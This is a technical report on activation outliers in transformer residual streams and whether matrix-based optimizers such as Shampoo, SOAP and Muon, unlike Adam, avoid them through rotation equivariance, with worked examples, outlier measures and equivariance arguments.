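# Shampoo, SOAP and Muon and their effect on activation outliers in transformers

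## Activation outliers, kurtosis and the privileged basis

Activation outliers are values inside a neural network that are far larger than the values around them. A transformer represents each token as a vector of activations, which it updates layer by layer. In many trained transformers, a few coordinates of this vector hold values ten or twenty times the size of their neighbours, and occasionally thousands of times. These tend to be the same coordinates whatever the text. The outliers make it hard to run a model in low-precision arithmetic. They are also puzzling, because almost nothing in the transformer's design gives one coordinate a different role from another.

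One possible cause of activation outliers is the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes during training. The usual choice, Adam, rescales the step for each weight by that weight's own gradient history, so it works along the coordinate axes. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) provisionally attributes the outliers to Adam after ruling out other explanations. Shampoo, SOAP and Muon are newer optimizers that transform the gradient of a whole weight matrix at once. If Adam's separate treatment of each weight causes the outliers, models trained with these three should have few or none. But the reported numbers differ between papers, and there is more than one kind of outlier.

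### The residual stream and its rotation symmetry

The residual stream is the vector h that the layers revise. It has d coordinates per token, where d ranges from several hundred in small models to tens of thousands in the largest. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer reads from the stream by computing Ah with a matrix A, applies a nonlinear operation (attention or a small feed-forward network) to get z, and adds Bz back to the stream, where B is a second matrix. Both matrices are full, so every coordinate of h can feed into every input of the layer.

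The stream's coordinates should be arbitrary, because we can rotate the stream without changing the model's predictions. For any orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), we can replace the embedding matrix E, which produces the first h, with QE. We also replace every writing matrix B with QB and every reading matrix A with AQᵀ, including the last one, which turns the stream into predictions. The stream then holds Qh instead of h, and each layer computes AQᵀQh = Ah, as before. Each coordinate of the new stream can be a blend of all the old ones, so nothing about the function itself can make any particular coordinate special.

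Normalization complicates the picture a little. Before a layer reads the stream, most current models apply RMSNorm, which divides h by the root mean square of its coordinates. A rotation preserves length, so rotating and then normalizing gives the same vector as normalizing and then rotating. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, used this to prove that the replacement above leaves the output of any transformer with RMSNorm unchanged. (With no normalization at all, any invertible matrix would do in place of Q.)

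Two details still break the symmetry. RMSNorm usually has a learned gain for each coordinate, and *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that a diagonal matrix of gains does not commute with a rotation unless all the gains are equal. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1). In a trained model, Ashkboos and colleagues remove both without changing the function by multiplying the gains into the reading matrices and the mean subtraction into the writing matrices. During training, however, the gains are separate parameters, one per coordinate, so they distinguish the coordinate axes from other directions whatever the optimizer.

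The symmetry also holds in practice. In 2023 Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a single shared gain, then multiplied a random rotation into all its matrices. The rotation changed the test loss, about 3.02 nats, much less than retraining with a different random seed does.

A strong signal in the residual stream should be spread across many coordinates. A component of length 30 pointing in a random direction of a 1,000-dimensional space adds only about 30/√1000 ≈ 0.95 to a typical coordinate. When particular coordinates stand out anyway, the axes form a privileged basis, which means they differ, statistically or in meaning, from randomly chosen directions.

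### Outlier features, massive activations and attention sinks

In theory, no dimension of the stream should matter more than another, but Caples and Neuhaus note that in practice their scales vary widely. The best-known measurements are in *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), which reports coordinates up to 20 times larger than the rest. It counts a coordinate as an outlier feature if it reaches a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% of token positions. In models of 6.7 billion parameters, the outliers affected 75% of positions, well above the 6% threshold, and there were about 150,000 outlying values per sequence, all in six coordinates. Setting those six to zero worsened perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 600 to 1,000%, whereas zeroing six random coordinates worsened it by about 0.1%. Small models have outliers too. In a model of 200 million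 parameters, Elhage and colleagues found that 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 somewhere in a typical layer.

Massive activations are a rarer and more extreme kind of outlier. As a rule of thumb, their magnitude is above 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined hidden states of LLaMA2-7B with about 40,000 values each and found at most four such activations. They were in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest had a magnitude of 2,622, against a median of 0.2. These values barely depend on the input and behave like constants that the network needs. Replacing them with their averages did not reduce accuracy, but setting them to zero lowered mean accuracy on a set of standard tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%.

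An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a great deal of attention although it carries little information. Sinks are defined by attention weights, not by coordinates of the residual stream. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that the first token received 52% of all attention in a pretrained GPT2-Medium. Their explanation is that the softmax function forces each head's attention to sum to 1, so even when no token is relevant to a head, its attention must go somewhere, and the first token is the only one that every token can attend to.

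The three often occur together and are easy to confuse. Sun, Chen and colleagues applied a slightly stricter version of the Dettmers criterion to LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B and found 10 and 25 outlier features, none of them in a coordinate that held massive activations. In the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, however, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found that coordinate 1423 had both a massive activation at the first token and persistently large values at most other tokens.

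Interventions separate attention sinks, massive activations and outlier features better than overlap counts do. Kaul and colleagues removed nearly all attention sinks from a GPT-2 model of 130 million parameters, but the outlier features remained. They added 1 to the denominator of the softmax, which allows a head to attend to nothing. The share of cases in which the first token drew the most attention dropped from 52.7% to 2.4%. Kurtosis, a measure of heavy tails defined below, fell from 515 to 175 at the first token but hardly changed at the other tokens, going from 142 to 144. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has a learned sink built into its attention, Qiu and colleagues found neither attention sinks nor massive activations, but the persistently large coordinates were still there. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) showed that a change of normalization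 can remove massive activations while leaving attention sinks in place.

Why a value is large is a separate question from why it lies on an axis. A network may well need a large constant component in its residual stream, but a large component in an oblique direction could often serve the same purpose. Qiu and colleagues offer one reason why an axis might be better. A large value in one coordinate makes RMSNorm shrink all the others, and a tiny gain on that coordinate (they report 0.006, against an average of about 1) then removes the large value itself. This requires a separate gain for each coordinate, so it works only along the axes. It can't be the full explanation, because when Kaul and colleagues replaced the separate gains with a single shared one, under Adam, kurtosis fell from 230 to 140, which is still very high.

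### Four measures and their zero points

A fixed threshold such as 6 depends on the overall scale of a model's activations, so most later work uses ratios.

Per-token kurtosis treats the d coordinates of one token's vector as a sample from a distribution. With μ for the mean of the coordinates,

kurtosis = mean of (xⱼ − μ)⁴ ÷ [mean of (xⱼ − μ)²]²

where both means run over the coordinates j. The fourth power gives large values great weight. A Gaussian distribution scores 3 and heavier tails score more. Researchers then average over tokens, and sometimes over layers. Excess kurtosis is the same quantity minus 3, so that a Gaussian scores 0.

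Neuron-RMS kurtosis reverses the order of operations. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, first compute the typical size of each coordinate over n inputs, sⱼ = √(mean of xⱼ² over the inputs), and only then compare the coordinates:

neuron-RMS kurtosis = mean of sⱼ⁴ ÷ [mean of sⱼ²]²

This version of kurtosis does not subtract the mean, unlike the textbook definition. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) also uses an uncentred version and notes the difference. The score ranges from 1, when all coordinates have the same typical size, to nearly d, the number of coordinates, when one is much larger than the rest.

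The max-to-median ratio, or MMR, is simpler: the largest absolute value in a vector divided by the median absolute value, usually averaged over inputs. Its minimum is 1 and it has no upper limit. Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outliers*, compute it token by token on the output of the last transformer block. (Their abstract expands the abbreviation as "max-to-mean ratio", but the body of the paper uses the median.)

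The kurtosis value that indicates "no outliers" is therefore 3, 0 or about 1, depending on the paper. Papers also group entries differently. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) reports kurtosis by activation channel, while *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) computes it over whole tensors and over blocks of 16 × 16 entries. Comparing values from different conventions therefore means little. Kaul and colleagues also show that, in a simple model with one dominant coordinate, kurtosis grows in proportion to the width d, so a wider network can have higher kurtosis even if its outliers are no worse.

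### A worked example

For example, a vector might have 1,000 coordinates, one equal to 30 and the other 999 equal to 1 or −1, with the signs mixed so that the mean is close to zero. The mean square is (999 + 900)/1000 = 1.899 and the mean fourth power is (999 + 810,000)/1000 = 811.0, so the kurtosis is 811.0/1.899² ≈ 225. The MMR is 30/1 = 30. The mixed signs matter for the centred formula, which subtracts the mean. If all the small coordinates were +1, the subtraction would reduce them to nearly zero, and the kurtosis would rise to 998.

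A random rotation preserves the vector's length but makes its coordinates look like draws from a Gaussian with variance 1.899. The kurtosis drops to about 3 and the MMR to about 5. The MMR is about 5 because, among 1,000 Gaussian draws, the largest absolute value is typically near 3.4 standard deviations and the median absolute value is near 0.67.

Neuron-RMS kurtosis is computed over many inputs. Suppose the value 30 is the same for every input while the signs of the small coordinates vary independently. Before the rotation, the RMS values are 30 and 1, so the score is again 225. After the rotation, the constant component adds an amount to each coordinate that is the same for every input but differs between coordinates. The squared RMS of a coordinate becomes roughly 1 + 0.9g², where g is a standard Gaussian draw. Its mean is 1.9 and the mean of its square is 1 + 1.8 + 2.43 = 5.23, so the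 score is 5.23/1.9² ≈ 1.45.

| Measure | Before rotation | After random rotation | Value that means "no outliers" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token kurtosis | 225 | about 3 | 3 |
| Excess kurtosis | 222 | about 0 | 0 |
| Neuron-RMS kurtosis | 225 | about 1.45 | about 1 |
| MMR | 30 | about 5 | about 5 for Gaussian values at this width |

The score of 1.45 is above the minimum of 1 even though no axis is special any more. A randomly rotated representation has an expected neuron-RMS kurtosis of about 1 + 2·tr(Σ²)/(tr Σ)², where Σ is the matrix of average products of pairs of coordinates. The fraction tr(Σ²)/(tr Σ)² is near 0 when the activations spread evenly over many directions and reaches 1 when they all lie along a single direction. Any score between 1 and roughly 3 can therefore occur even when no axis is special.

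The measures also respond differently to massive activations. LLaMA2-7B's largest activation is 2,622, at one token. In a sequence of 4,096 tokens, even if that coordinate were zero at every other token, its root-mean-square size would be 2,622/√4096 ≈ 41, about 200 times the median magnitude. One token can thus produce a high neuron-RMS kurtosis when no outlier feature is present, but it adds only about 3 to an MMR averaged over the sequence. Kaul and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the first token separately from the others.

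### Why arbitrary axes give a kurtosis of 3

Elhage and colleagues explained in 2023 why the kurtosis should be 3 when a model has no preferred axes. Suppose that a token's activation vector is a sum of features, each a strength multiplied by a direction. Without preferred axes, each direction is random. We can draw a random direction in d dimensions by drawing d independent Gaussian numbers and scaling the resulting vector to length 1, so its coordinates are, up to scale, Gaussian samples. They stay Gaussian when we multiply by the strengths and add the features together. The coordinates of the whole vector therefore look like d samples from one Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3. This holds for any strengths, even if one feature is enormous and the rest are small, provided the features' directions are unrelated to the axes.

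Even without a privileged basis, the kurtosis of a single vector with 1,000 coordinates typically differs from 3 by about 0.15, which is one reason to average over many tokens. As a check, the same team applied a fixed random rotation to the activations of a trained model, which lowered their kurtosis from far above 3 to almost exactly 3.

A kurtosis clearly above 3 shows a privileged basis, at least in the statistical sense, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out. If every coordinate encoded its own feature and the strengths of those features followed a Gaussian distribution, the axes would be meaningful and the kurtosis would still be 3. Elhage and colleagues thought this unlikely, because many features seem to be sparse (absent from most tokens), and sparse features produce heavy tails. Even so, an optimizer that brings kurtosis down to 3 has removed the outliers without necessarily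 making the axes arbitrary. Other tests are needed to find out whether individual coordinates still carry meaning.

### Why one large value spoils low-bit quantization

Quantization stores numbers as small integers to save memory and computing time. The common absmax scheme uses one scale factor to map the largest absolute value in a group to the largest available integer, then rounds everything else to the nearest step. With 4 bits the integers run from −7 to 7. In the example vector, the outlier of 30 makes each step 30/7 ≈ 4.3 wide, so all 999 coordinates of size 1 round to zero. After the random rotation, the largest value is about 4.7 and the step shrinks to about 0.7, so rounding preserves most of the vector. The method in *QuaRot* (2024) rotates trained models for this reason. Giving each token its own scale confines the rounding error from a massive activation to the few tokens that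 have one, but it does little against outlier features, which appear in nearly every token's vector. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Dettmers and colleagues measured a perplexity of 12.45 at full precision, 19.08 with 8-bit integers and one scale per tensor, and 16.49 with one scale per token. Keeping the few outlier coordinates in 16 bits brought it back to 12.46. Large outliers increase rounding error, but Vlassis and colleagues found that neither MMR nor kurtosis predicted which of their models, trained with six different optimizers, would stay accurate after quantization.

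## How Adam, Shampoo, SOAP and Muon turn a gradient into an update

For each m × n weight matrix W, training computes a gradient G, a matrix of the same shape whose entry Gᵢⱼ is the rate at which the loss changes as Wᵢⱼ increases. Plain gradient descent subtracts ηG from W, where the learning rate η is a small positive number. Adam, Shampoo, SOAP and Muon subtract η times a different matrix, which they compute from G and earlier gradients.

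### Adam

Adam maintains two running averages for each weight matrix:

M ← β₁M + (1 − β₁)G

S ← β₂S + (1 − β₂)(G ⊙ G)

W ← W − η M/(√S + ε)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the square root and division also work entry by entry. M, the momentum, smooths out noise between batches. S, the second moment, tracks the typical squared size of each entry of the gradient. The constants β₁ and β₂ (0.9 and 0.999 are common choices) set how slowly M and S change, and ε, often 10⁻⁸, prevents division by zero. Implementations also correct M and S for starting at zero. AdamW, a popular version, also shrinks all the weights slightly at each step.

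At the first step, the corrected averages are M = G and S = G ⊙ G. Each nonzero entry of the step is then Gᵢⱼ/|Gᵢⱼ|, which is +1 or −1, so a weight whose gradient is 0.001 moves as far as one whose gradient is 10. Later steps are less uniform, but every weight still has its own divisor.

Researchers often call such optimizers "diagonal", by comparison with an older method, Adagrad. Full Adagrad stacks the entries of G into a vector g, sums ggᵀ over all steps in a matrix H, and takes the step H^(−1/2)g. This accounts for correlations between every pair of weights, but for a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, H would have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. *SOAP* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2024) describes Adam as a diagonal approximation to Adagrad. Adam keeps one number per weight and ignores the correlations.

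### Shampoo and SOAP

Shampoo is a compromise between the two. It stores one matrix for the rows of the gradient and one for the columns:

L ← L + GGᵀ

R ← R + GᵀG

W ← W − η L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4)

Entry (i, k) of GGᵀ is the dot product of rows i and k of G, so the m × m matrix L measures how the rows of the gradient vary together. The n × n matrix R does the same for the columns. To compute L^(−1/4), we first write L = P_L Λ P_Lᵀ, where the columns of P_L are the eigenvectors of L and Λ is a diagonal matrix of its eigenvalues. We then raise each eigenvalue to the power −1/4. Multiplying by L^(−1/4) damps the gradient most along the eigenvectors where past gradients were largest. These eigenvectors depend on the gradients and generally do not line up with the coordinate axes.

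Practical versions of Shampoo often replace the sums in this formula with running averages, add a small multiple of the identity to L and R for stability, and change the exponent from −1/4 to −1/2.

SOAP is based on a result about the version of Shampoo with exponent −1/2. Vyas and colleagues proved that an idealized form of this version is equivalent to running Adafactor in the eigenbasis of L and R. Adafactor is a memory-saving relative of Adam that approximates S from its row and column totals. For gradients expressed in the eigenbasis, the average sum of squares along row i equals λᵢ, the i-th eigenvalue of L, and the average sum of squares down column j equals μⱼ, the j-th eigenvalue of R. Both algorithms therefore divide entry (i, j) by the square root of λᵢμⱼ/Σλ.

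If Shampoo is Adafactor in a rotated basis, one can just as well run Adam there, and that is SOAP. With P_L and P_R for the eigenvectors of L and R, which SOAP keeps as running averages, each step computes

G′ = P_Lᵀ G P_R

M′ = P_Lᵀ M P_R

S ← β₂S + (1 − β₂)(G′ ⊙ G′)

W ← W − η P_L [M′/√(S + ε)] P_Rᵀ

The first two lines rotate the gradient and the momentum into the eigenbasis, and the last line rotates the finished step back. If P_L and P_R were both the identity matrix, SOAP would be Adam. SOAP thus still gives each coordinate its own divisor, but the coordinates come from the gradients and change as training goes on. (OrthoAdam, another variant of Adam, also works in a rotated basis, but a random one that it fixes in advance.)

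### Muon

Muon stores only the momentum M, with no second moments. Its step uses the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ, in which U and V have orthonormal columns and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative numbers, the singular values. The decomposition splits M into a set of input directions (the columns of V), a matching set of output directions (the columns of U) and the strength of each link between them. Muon keeps the directions and sets every nonzero strength to 1:

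W ← W − η UVᵀ

This is orthogonalization. A gradient often has a few very large singular values and many small ones, and Muon gives them all equal weight.

Computing a singular value decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates UVᵀ with Newton-Schulz iterations, which need only matrix multiplication. The procedure first divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which brings every singular value to 1 or below. It then repeats

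X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

with fixed coefficients a, b and c. Substituting X = UΣVᵀ gives (XXᵀ)X = UΣ³Vᵀ and (XXᵀ)²X = UΣ⁵Vᵀ, so U and V stay as they are and each singular value σ becomes aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵. As *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) explains, the task is then to find coefficients for which a few repetitions bring any positive σ close to 1.

The simplest choice is a = 3/2, b = −1/2 and c = 0. If M has singular values 3 and 1, the initial division turns them into 0.949 and 0.316. The larger one reaches 0.996 after one iteration. The smaller one takes five iterations to get that close to 1, going through 0.459, 0.640, 0.829, 0.958 and 0.997. Better coefficients bring very small singular values near 1 in fewer iterations. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026), a report from NVIDIA, uses 16 iterations with tuned coefficients. It also tests a version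 of Muon that computes UVᵀ exactly, which had a slightly lower training loss than ordinary Muon.

Muon's steps need rescaling to match the size of Adam's. The entries of an orthogonalized m × n matrix have a root mean square of 1/√max(m, n), whereas those of Adam's first step are all about 1 in size. Khona and colleagues multiply Muon's step by √max(m, n) and then by about 0.2, which reflects the typical size of Adam's later steps. Rescaling the whole matrix changes how far the weights move but not their direction.

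### Why the three coincide without averaging

Shampoo, SOAP and Muon look quite different, but they take the same step if we switch off all the averaging, so that each uses only the current gradient. Khona and colleagues show this by writing G = UΣVᵀ. Then

GGᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ and GᵀG = VΣ²Vᵀ

because the inner factors VᵀV and UᵀU are identity matrices. For Shampoo, the inverse fourth roots are UΣ^(−1/2)Uᵀ and VΣ^(−1/2)Vᵀ, and the step is

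UΣ^(−1/2)Uᵀ · UΣVᵀ · VΣ^(−1/2)Vᵀ = U(Σ^(−1/2) Σ Σ^(−1/2))Vᵀ = UVᵀ

For SOAP, the eigenvectors are P_L = U and P_R = V, so the rotated gradient is G′ = UᵀGV = Σ. Adam's first step replaces each nonzero entry by its sign, which turns Σ into the identity matrix, and rotating back gives UVᵀ again. Muon produces UVᵀ by definition. (For SOAP the singular values must be distinct. If two are equal, the eigenvectors are not unique, and P_L and P_R may not match up.)

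If the exponent is −1/2 instead of −1/4, the same calculation gives UΣ⁻¹Vᵀ, apart from an overall scale, so the weakest direction in the gradient gets the largest step. Even with −1/4, Shampoo's step in a real run is usually not an orthogonalized matrix, because L and R combine gradients from many batches, each with its own singular vectors.

### A gradient in two coordinate systems

Adam and Muon take the same first step when the gradient is the 2 × 2 matrix G = diag(3, 1). Adam replaces 3 and 1 by their signs and leaves the zeros alone, which gives the identity matrix. Muon also gives the identity, because G has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ with U = V = I, so UVᵀ = I.

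Now describe the same gradient in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees. It becomes

QGQᵀ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]], where Q = (1/√2)[[1, −1], [1, 1]]

All four entries are now positive, so Adam's first step is [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. To compare this with the first result, we rotate it back and get diag(2, 0). Adam now moves twice as far as before along the first direction and not at all along the second. The rotated gradient still has singular values 3 and 1 and is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so Muon's step is again the identity, and rotating it back doesn't change it.

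| Optimizer | First step for G = diag(3, 1) | First step for the rotated G, after rotating back |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | diag(3, 1) | diag(3, 1) |
| Adam | diag(1, 1) | diag(2, 0) |
| Shampoo, SOAP and Muon | diag(1, 1) | diag(1, 1) |

This example rotates the rows and the columns together. A rotation of the residual stream affects only one side of each weight matrix. It changes the gradient from G to GQᵀ for a matrix that reads from the stream, and from G to QG for a matrix that writes to it. Adam's step still changes when only one side is rotated. If we rotate only the columns of diag(3, 1), by 30 degrees, Adam's first step is [[1.37, 0.37], [−0.37, 1.37]] after we undo the rotation, while Muon's is still the identity.

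### The symmetry argument

An optimizer has rotation equivariance if rotating the parameters before training and undoing the rotation afterwards leaves the result unchanged. With this property, the case against special coordinates needs three premises:

1. Rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the loss unchanged.
2. The random initial weights are just as likely to take any given set of values as the rotated version of those values.
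3. The optimizer is rotation equivariant.

Suppose a run starts from weights θ. If a second run starts from a rotated copy of θ and sees the same data, its gradients and steps are rotated in the same way, so it ends in a rotated copy of the first run's trained model. The two starting points are equally likely, so the two trained models are too. Because this holds for every rotation, the activation vector h for any given token is equally likely to point in any direction, and no coordinate can be special on average over random seeds.

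By the same argument, the kurtosis of h in a single run should be close to 3, as with the random feature directions discussed earlier, even if the residual stream contains a very large component.

An optimizer that violates the third premise could produce outliers on the axes, but the argument doesn't prove that it will or show how large they would be. Adam is a possible cause of outliers because it lacks equivariance, but only experiments can show that it is the actual cause.

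Adam's update does transform consistently under a smaller group of changes, the signed permutations. If the gradient's coordinates are reordered and some of their signs are flipped, the update changes in the same way, because Adam squares each entry separately and squaring removes the signs. Adam therefore has no built-in preference for any particular coordinate. If the initialization of LLaMA2-7B treated all coordinates alike, a different random seed could just as easily have put its massive activations in two other coordinates. This is an inference from the symmetry. It implies that if Adam produced a privileged basis, the axes as a set would differ from oblique directions, but which coordinates became outliers would be random.

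### Which optimizers are equivariant

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves equivariance for gradient descent (with or without momentum), Muon, Shampoo and "scalar-Adam", a modified Adam that divides all entries by a single shared number. The proofs concern models that multiply two matrices as ABᵀ. Rotating both matrices, by replacing A with AQ and B with BQ, leaves the product unchanged, much as rotating the residual stream leaves a transformer's output unchanged.

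For Muon, the reason is visible in the Newton-Schulz formula. If we replace X by XQ, the product XXᵀ stays the same because QQᵀ = I, so each iteration returns its old result multiplied by Q. Equivariance therefore holds for any number of iterations, even when the approximation to UVᵀ is poor. For Shampoo, replacing every G by GQ leaves L unchanged and turns R into QᵀRQ, whose inverse fourth root is QᵀR^(−1/4)Q. The step becomes

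L^(−1/4) GQ · QᵀR^(−1/4)Q = (L^(−1/4) G R^(−1/4))Q

which is the old step, rotated. Adding a multiple of the identity to L and R changes nothing in this calculation.

The same reasoning applies to SOAP, which is not on Singh's list, if its eigenvectors are exact. The eigenvectors of QᵀRQ are the columns of QᵀP_R, so the rotated gradient is P_LᵀGQQᵀP_R = P_LᵀGP_R, the same matrix G′ as before. The Adam step inside SOAP therefore receives the same input as in the unrotated run, and the final multiplication restores the rotation. The arbitrary sign of each eigenvector doesn't matter, because flipping the sign of Adam's input only flips the sign of its output.

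Adam, RMSProp, signSGD, Lion and Adafactor are not equivariant under these rotations. Singh proved that a rule that applies the same function to every entry of the gradient is equivariant only if that function is linear. More generally, a rule that uses only the current gradient G is equivariant exactly when its step has the form H(GGᵀ)G, where H(GGᵀ) is a matrix that depends only on GGᵀ.

Without averaging, both Adam and Muon take the step that lowers the loss most, to first order, among all steps up to a certain size. Adam measures size by the largest entry of the step, so the permitted steps form a cube, and the best one is a corner where every entry is +1 or −1. Rotating the cube moves its corners, so Adam's step depends on the choice of coordinates. Muon measures size by the largest singular value, which stays the same when we rotate the matrix.

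Singh then measured how much a rotation changes what Adam learns. The task was to reconstruct a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from random measurements that infinitely many matrices fit perfectly. Singh ran Adam on twelve instances of the problem, each from its original starting point, from four randomly rotated versions of it, and from a version with reordered coordinates and flipped signs. All the starting points represented the same product matrix. The rotations changed the matrix Adam learned by 0.332 of its size on average (range 0.276 to 0.402). The reordering and sign flips moved the starting parameters just as far but changed the learned matrix by only 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. Under gradient descent and scalar-Adam, neither kind of change made a difference beyond rounding error.

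Rotation changed which solution Adam found, but the two solutions fit the measurements almost equally well, and the rotated runs were not systematically better or worse at recovering the true matrix. Similarly, a model might reach the same loss with or without outliers.

Singh added Muon in a second experiment, on a small transformer that learned addition modulo 47. The experiment trained pairs of models that initially computed the same function, but one model in each pair had the query and key matrices of each attention head rotated. After one step of Adam, the two models' outputs had a relative difference of 0.0036, about 10,000 times as much as after a tiny random disturbance of the weights. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. With Muon, the two models were indistinguishable after the first step. They drifted apart later, but so did a pair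 that differed only by the tiny disturbance, so rounding errors explain the drift.

Singh's transformer experiments rotate the space inside each attention head but not the residual stream, and they measure the distance between models rather than the size of activations. They therefore don't test whether an equivariant optimizer leaves the residual stream without outliers. The prediction that it should is an inference from the symmetry argument and requires all three premises.

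### Where practice departs from the premises

Real training runs violate the premises in several places, even when the optimizer's name is Muon, Shampoo or SOAP.

The most important exception is that Adam usually still trains some of the parameters. Vyas and colleagues use AdamW for all one-dimensional parameters, such as biases and normalization gains, and Khona and colleagues do the same alongside both Muon and SOAP. Muon is designed for hidden layers, and most implementations train the embedding matrix with Adam. This matrix produces the first vector in the residual stream, so the stream depends on Adam's coordinate axes from the start. The hidden layers then train on activations and gradients that depend on those axes, and even a perfectly equivariant step carries that dependence into their weights. This report later describes measurements of the size of this effect in a model with 1.4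 billion parameters.

Unequal normalization gains break the assumed symmetry of the loss, whichever optimizer is used. Restoring it requires removing the gains or sharing a single gain across all coordinates.

The premise about initial weights is easier to satisfy. If the entries of a matrix are independent Gaussian draws with equal variance, rotating the matrix leaves its distribution unchanged. This is not exactly true of uniform draws. Singh notes that weight decay is harmless, since it multiplies every weight by the same number slightly below 1 and therefore commutes with rotations.

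SOAP approximates its eigenvectors and refreshes them only periodically, for instance every ten steps. Each refresh multiplies L by the old P_L and makes the columns of the result orthonormal again with a QR decomposition, then does the same for R and P_R. In exact arithmetic this procedure also rotates along with the gradients, so out-of-date eigenvectors do not by themselves favour the coordinate axes. Singh makes the same point about cached matrices in Shampoo.

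Old eigenvectors can make training unstable, however. Khona and colleagues found that they caused loss spikes in a 621-million-parameter model trained with batches of 12.5 million tokens, and an 8-billion-parameter model diverged. Refreshing the eigenvectors at every step, with the current gradient included, solved the problem.

SOAP's other shortcut is to use the identity instead of eigenvectors for very long dimensions, such as the vocabulary side of the embedding matrix. On that side SOAP works along the coordinate axes, as Adam does, but those axes are tokens. If the residual-stream side keeps its eigenvectors, SOAP's update to the embeddings is still equivariant under rotations of the stream. An implementation that skipped the eigenvectors on both sides would be plain Adam.

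Many Shampoo implementations use grafting, which takes the direction of the step from Shampoo and the size from another optimizer, often Adam. If Adam supplies a separate size for every entry, Singh's proof no longer applies. A single size per layer is a milder violation, because it cannot favour one coordinate over another within a step, although the size may depend on the basis. Large systems also sometimes split a matrix into blocks and treat each block separately. This breaks the symmetry if the blocks divide the coordinates of the residual stream, since a rotation mixes coordinates from different blocks.

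Some newer versions of Muon deliberately make the update depend on the coordinate axes again. *MALT* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods that rescale each row or column of the step after orthogonalization, to prevent some neurons from receiving much smaller updates than others. Its own method, also called MALT, multiplies each row and each column of the momentum by a factor that depends on the size of the past gradients in that row or column, orthogonalizes the result and applies the same factors again. MALT performed better than Muon in training GPT-2 models but, unlike Muon, is not rotation equivariant.

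The effect of a row-wise version of Muon on the residual stream depends on whether the matrix writes to the stream or reads from it. In a writing matrix, each row belongs to one coordinate of the stream, so rescaling the rows singles out those coordinates. In a reading matrix, the rows belong to the layer's internal units and the columns to the stream. Rotating the stream preserves the length of every row, so rescaling the rows doesn't single out any stream coordinate. By this reasoning, row-wise Muon could bring some outliers back through the writing matrices.

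### Equivariance without orthogonalization

Replacing Adam with Muon makes the steps equivariant and makes all their nonzero singular values equal. If outliers disappear, either change could be responsible. Each property can occur without the other, so their effects can be studied separately.

Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) built optimizers that keep the gradient's singular vectors but do not set its singular values to 1, which they describe in *Muon is Not That Special*. One family, Freon, uses the step (GGᵀ)^(−c)G, which changes each singular value σ to σ^(1−2c). Setting c = 0 gives gradient descent, and c = 1/2 gives Muon. When c is above 1/2, the weakest directions in the gradient get the largest steps. For example, c = 1 turns diag(3, 1) into diag(1/3, 1). In GPT-2 training, values of c around 2/3 worked about as well as Muon.

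The other optimizer, Kaon, repeatedly applies the chaotic map σ → 4.1σ(1 − σ²)² to the singular values, which effectively replaces them with random noise. Kaon also closely matched Muon's validation loss, so the exact singular values mattered little. Large singular values do seem to need some restraint, because gradient descent performed worse than Muon, and removing only the largest ones closed just part of the gap.

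Shumaylov and colleagues prove equivariance for Freon with c = 1. Singh's theorem extends this to the rest of the Freon family and to Kaon, since all of these steps have the form H(GGᵀ)G. Equal singular values are therefore not necessary for equivariance or for good training. In practice, a chaotic map would magnify rounding errors and soon make two runs that differ only by a rotation diverge, but it would not favour any axis.

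An optimizer can also orthogonalize its update without being equivariant. In *Delving into Muon and Beyond*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested AdamZ, which divides the momentum entry by entry, as Adam does, and then orthogonalizes the result. For the gradient diag(3, 1), its first step is the identity. If that gradient is rotated by 45 degrees, the Adam stage gives [[1, 1], [1, 1]], which has only one nonzero singular value. Orthogonalizing this matrix and rotating it back gives diag(1, 0) instead of the identity. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the best validation losses were 2.871 for Adam, 2.879 for AdamZ and 2.887 for Muon.

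With losses this close, comparing outliers in these models could help show whether equivariance or equal singular values matter for preventing them. If equivariance prevents outliers, Freon and Kaon should prevent them about as well as Muon does, and AdamZ should not. If equal singular values prevent them, AdamZ should succeed and Kaon should fail. Both predictions are inferences from the form of the update rules and assume that using Adam for the embeddings and gains does not hide the difference.

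## Training in rotated bases and with SGD

In March 2023, Elhage and colleagues considered three possible causes of the broken rotation symmetry in the residual stream: LayerNorm, floating-point rounding errors, and Adam. They tested the first two directly in a model with 200 million parameters and arrived at Adam by elimination. In 2024, other researchers tested Adam itself by replacing it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or by running it in a rotated basis.

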